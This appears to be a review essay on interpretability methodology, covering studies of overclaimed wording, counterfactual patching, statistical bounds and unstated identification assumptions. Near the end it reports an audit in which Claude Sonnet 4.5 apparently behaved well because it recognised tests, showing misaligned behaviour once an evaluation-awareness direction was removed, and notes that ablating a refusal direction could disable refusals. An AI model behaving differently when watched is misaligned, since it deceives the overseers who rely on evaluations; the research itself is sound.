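In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a codebook to record two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. Probing counts as association, and patching, ablation and steering count as intervention. Among the words, "predicts" signals association, "mediates" signals intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" put a claim on the counterfactual rung. The score is

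gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

Of the 186 claims, 150 rested on interventions and 36 on observation alone. None used a method from the counterfactual rung. One claim, a conceptual analysis, received no score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5 per cent) used wording stronger than their method supports, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. In each of those 23, all from the 36 observational claims, the paper observed a correlation and wrote something like "the model encodes X".

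| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding circuits | 16 | 0.64 |
| Finding where a model stores knowledge | 3 | 0.50 |
| Other | 19 | 0.47 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 0.45 |
| Applied work | 7 | 0.35 |

Applied papers mostly report how well a system performs, which doesn't require words like "encodes". But seven papers are too few to measure the difference precisely. The rate was 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the gaps.

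### How firm the figure is

The 53.5 per cent depends heavily on who classifies the claims. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, reclassified all the claims with the same codebook. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance as substantial agreement. All seven put the wording on the same rung for only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large.

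Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent of claims in this automated rerun. In the original coding, it had worked interactively with human oversight and could look up papers. People checked 43 of the original entries against the papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, so the check offers little reassurance about the harder judgement of what an author claims by using the word "encodes".

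The codebook also counts "may encode" as "encodes", and it counts "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, although an author may just mean the circuit the paper has described. Reclassifying the 12 claims that exceeded their tests only because of such conventions lowers the rate to 47 per cent.

The paper is also inconsistent about its most important word, "encodes". The codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, but a checklist for authors at the end of the paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing study that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap under the codebook and no gap under the checklist.

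Joshi and colleagues say the rate should not be cited as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It measures what a reader could take the wording to mean. One of their examples is a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. The wording claimed more than the method supported, but several groups have independently replicated the findings.

### Counterfactuals that a run can settle

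Pearl's ladder was not designed for neural networks. In medicine, counterfactuals are hard because no one can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it and recovered. A trial on other patients gives only an average effect. Pearl's procedure for a single case is therefore to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, change one thing, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed.

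Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching changes the activation but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps of answering a counterfactual question. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have said if layer 5 had held its activation from the Colosseum prompt. They would first ask what determined the answer "Paris" besides the recorded activations.

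Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variable is the input. A fixed input and a fixed edit therefore give one result, with no hidden circumstances to infer. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the patch gives the counterfactual answer directly.

The same applies to another claim that Joshi and colleagues place on the counterfactual rung, that a model would not have answered "Paris" without a certain attention head. To define the edit, whoever makes the claim has to specify what replaces the head's output and whether later components may respond to the change. One run then settles the claim for that prompt.

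Longer texts need more care because software picks each token partly at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats this randomness as the hidden circumstance. The software can add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its usual probability. For example, if "Paris" scores 2.0 and "Rome" 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6, the software picks "Paris" because its total is 2.1 and that of "Rome" is 1.6. If an edit lowers the score for "Paris" to 1.2, its total with the same random number falls to 1.3, and the software picks "Rome". New random numbers would mix the effect of the edit with chance. If the original numbers weren't saved, the paper's algorithm draws numbers that could have produced the observed text. Different draws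 may lead to different counterfactual texts, so the answer may then be only probable.

Changing a component and rerunning the model can show whether the output depends on that component, but this does not always identify what caused the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that the test misses a cause when another component is enough to produce the answer on its own. The paper also warns that these dependencies are not always transitive. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever head B's output is above 1. Ablating head A lowers B's output from 3 to 2, which leaves the answer unchanged, while ablating B lowers it to 0 and changes the answer. The answer depends on B, and B depends on A, but the answer does not depend on A.

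### What remains out of reach

The codebook's counterfactual rung includes both claims that one run can settle and claims that no number of runs can confirm. Outside tiny networks, nobody can confirm that a circuit is the only one that performs a task. Runs also cannot confirm that a feature means "honesty", because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the label depends on which examples a researcher compares.

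Their figures suggest that roughly 86 to 99 of the 185 claims, or 46 to 54 per cent, use counterfactual wording. No claim had a counterfactual method, so every claim worded this way counted as a gap. They include all 23 two-rung gaps. At most 13 of the one-rung gaps can come from the remaining observational claims, so at least 63 come from interventions that a paper described in counterfactual terms.

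Some of these claims may be about what would have happened on a single prompt, and rerunning the model could settle them. The published tables do not count these claims separately. There are probably few of them, because nearly all of the codebook's examples of counterfactual wording are phrases like "encodes" and "the circuit".

Most of the claims with counterfactual wording would still be partly refutable on the four-grade scale, because runs can contradict predictions that follow from them. For example, if no edit to a layer affects how the model handles sentiment, that is evidence against the claim that the layer encodes sentiment. The study therefore doesn't show that half of published claims are untestable.

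A claim can also exceed its test when its wording fits the method, because the experiment may have too few runs. Asiaee treats a typical score, such as the share of the logit difference that a patch restores, as an average over a stated set of inputs and edits. If the score lies between 0 and 1, the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

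The formula gives 738 runs for an error of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. It assumes that the researcher chose the number of runs beforehand. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin of error, and Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid under such monitoring. Joshi and colleagues do not account for sample size in their coding.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

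Lin and Liu's count instead concerns identification assumptions, their term for the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a claim about a mechanism. Patching, for example, relies on the patch not activating a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Econometricians are expected to state such assumptions when they claim to have found a cause. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, and also to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

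The ten papers examined covered circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) and probing. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them informally. Three received partial credit for testing an assumption, and none received full credit. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining why that score would single out the proposed mechanism.

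Lin and Liu measure whether authors tell readers what to check. An author who leaves an assumption unstated can still make a claim that running the model could refute. Running the model can often test the assumption too, as Liu and Chen did when they checked whether successful patches depended on later neurons outside their normal range.

Lin and Liu's evidence is thin even for that claim. They picked the ten papers by hand, one person coded them, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's abstract and details such as its title and venue, and an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains. Lin and Liu defend this as a check of the part that readers see first. The result therefore shows that the abstracts don't present such assumptions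 clearly, but not whether the full papers do. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much each abstract disclosed.

Some of the audit's descriptions also don't match the work they describe. According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction at right angles to the expected one had the same effect. Their actual argument, which Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe, is about a single direction that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues tested for this directly, so giving them only partial credit seems ungenerous. Lin and Liu also say that the original study of the Mary and John task patched 10 attention heads, but *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) puts that circuit at more than two dozen. Such errors don't affect the count of missing sections, but they are a reason for caution about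 codes that depend on a close reading.

### What the counts leave out

Lamsiyah and colleagues compiled a register of 138 SAE studies, but it doesn't show how many ran interventions. One of its labels covers editing a model's activations, choosing training data, and building separate classifiers. A missing label means only that the survey did not record that kind of contribution. The labels do give a rough idea of where the effort goes. Among studies on regulating behaviour, such as refusal or bias, 16 have the label for editing or building something, and 2 have the label for tracing how a model computes its output.

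None of these counts specifically samples alignment work. Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main interpretability methods, as did Lin and Liu. In the SAE register, safety or alignment is the main topic of 17 of the 138 studies. None of the three lists system cards among its sources. The 53.5 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to claims like those about Claude's awareness of being tested.

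### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers think the field should worry less about what its claims mean and more about whether its methods work. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team proposes judging methods by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal with future ones. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the SAEs rebuilt activations with few features, but says it learned far more from tasks. For example, its prediction that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be largely false.

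The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

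Researchers learned that the original result was unreliable without having to establish that this direction "encodes" awareness. But 8 per cent is a good estimate of how the model behaves outside tests only if the edit removed the awareness and did little else. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that awareness caused the behaviour and that the change was not a side effect of the edit. So the practical result still depends partly on what the direction represents.

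In their answer to the pragmatists, Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the task but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the proposal, adds that the risk grows as researchers optimise for the task.

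As a remedy, Joshi and colleagues propose stating the conditions under which the data determine what a method has found. To separate sentiment from topic, for instance, the data must include cases where one changes without the other. Researchers then know what to check before they rely on a method, but they still have to establish that the conditions hold for their model and data.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. If researchers don't know why a fix works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future models may differ greatly from current ones. Gao acknowledges that the goal is distant, since every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, and they have to use weaker ones.

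The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. One of its examples is the prediction that, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it will make a model comply with harmful requests. A success would leave open whether this is "the refusal direction", but it would show a developer that someone with the weights could disable the model's refusals.
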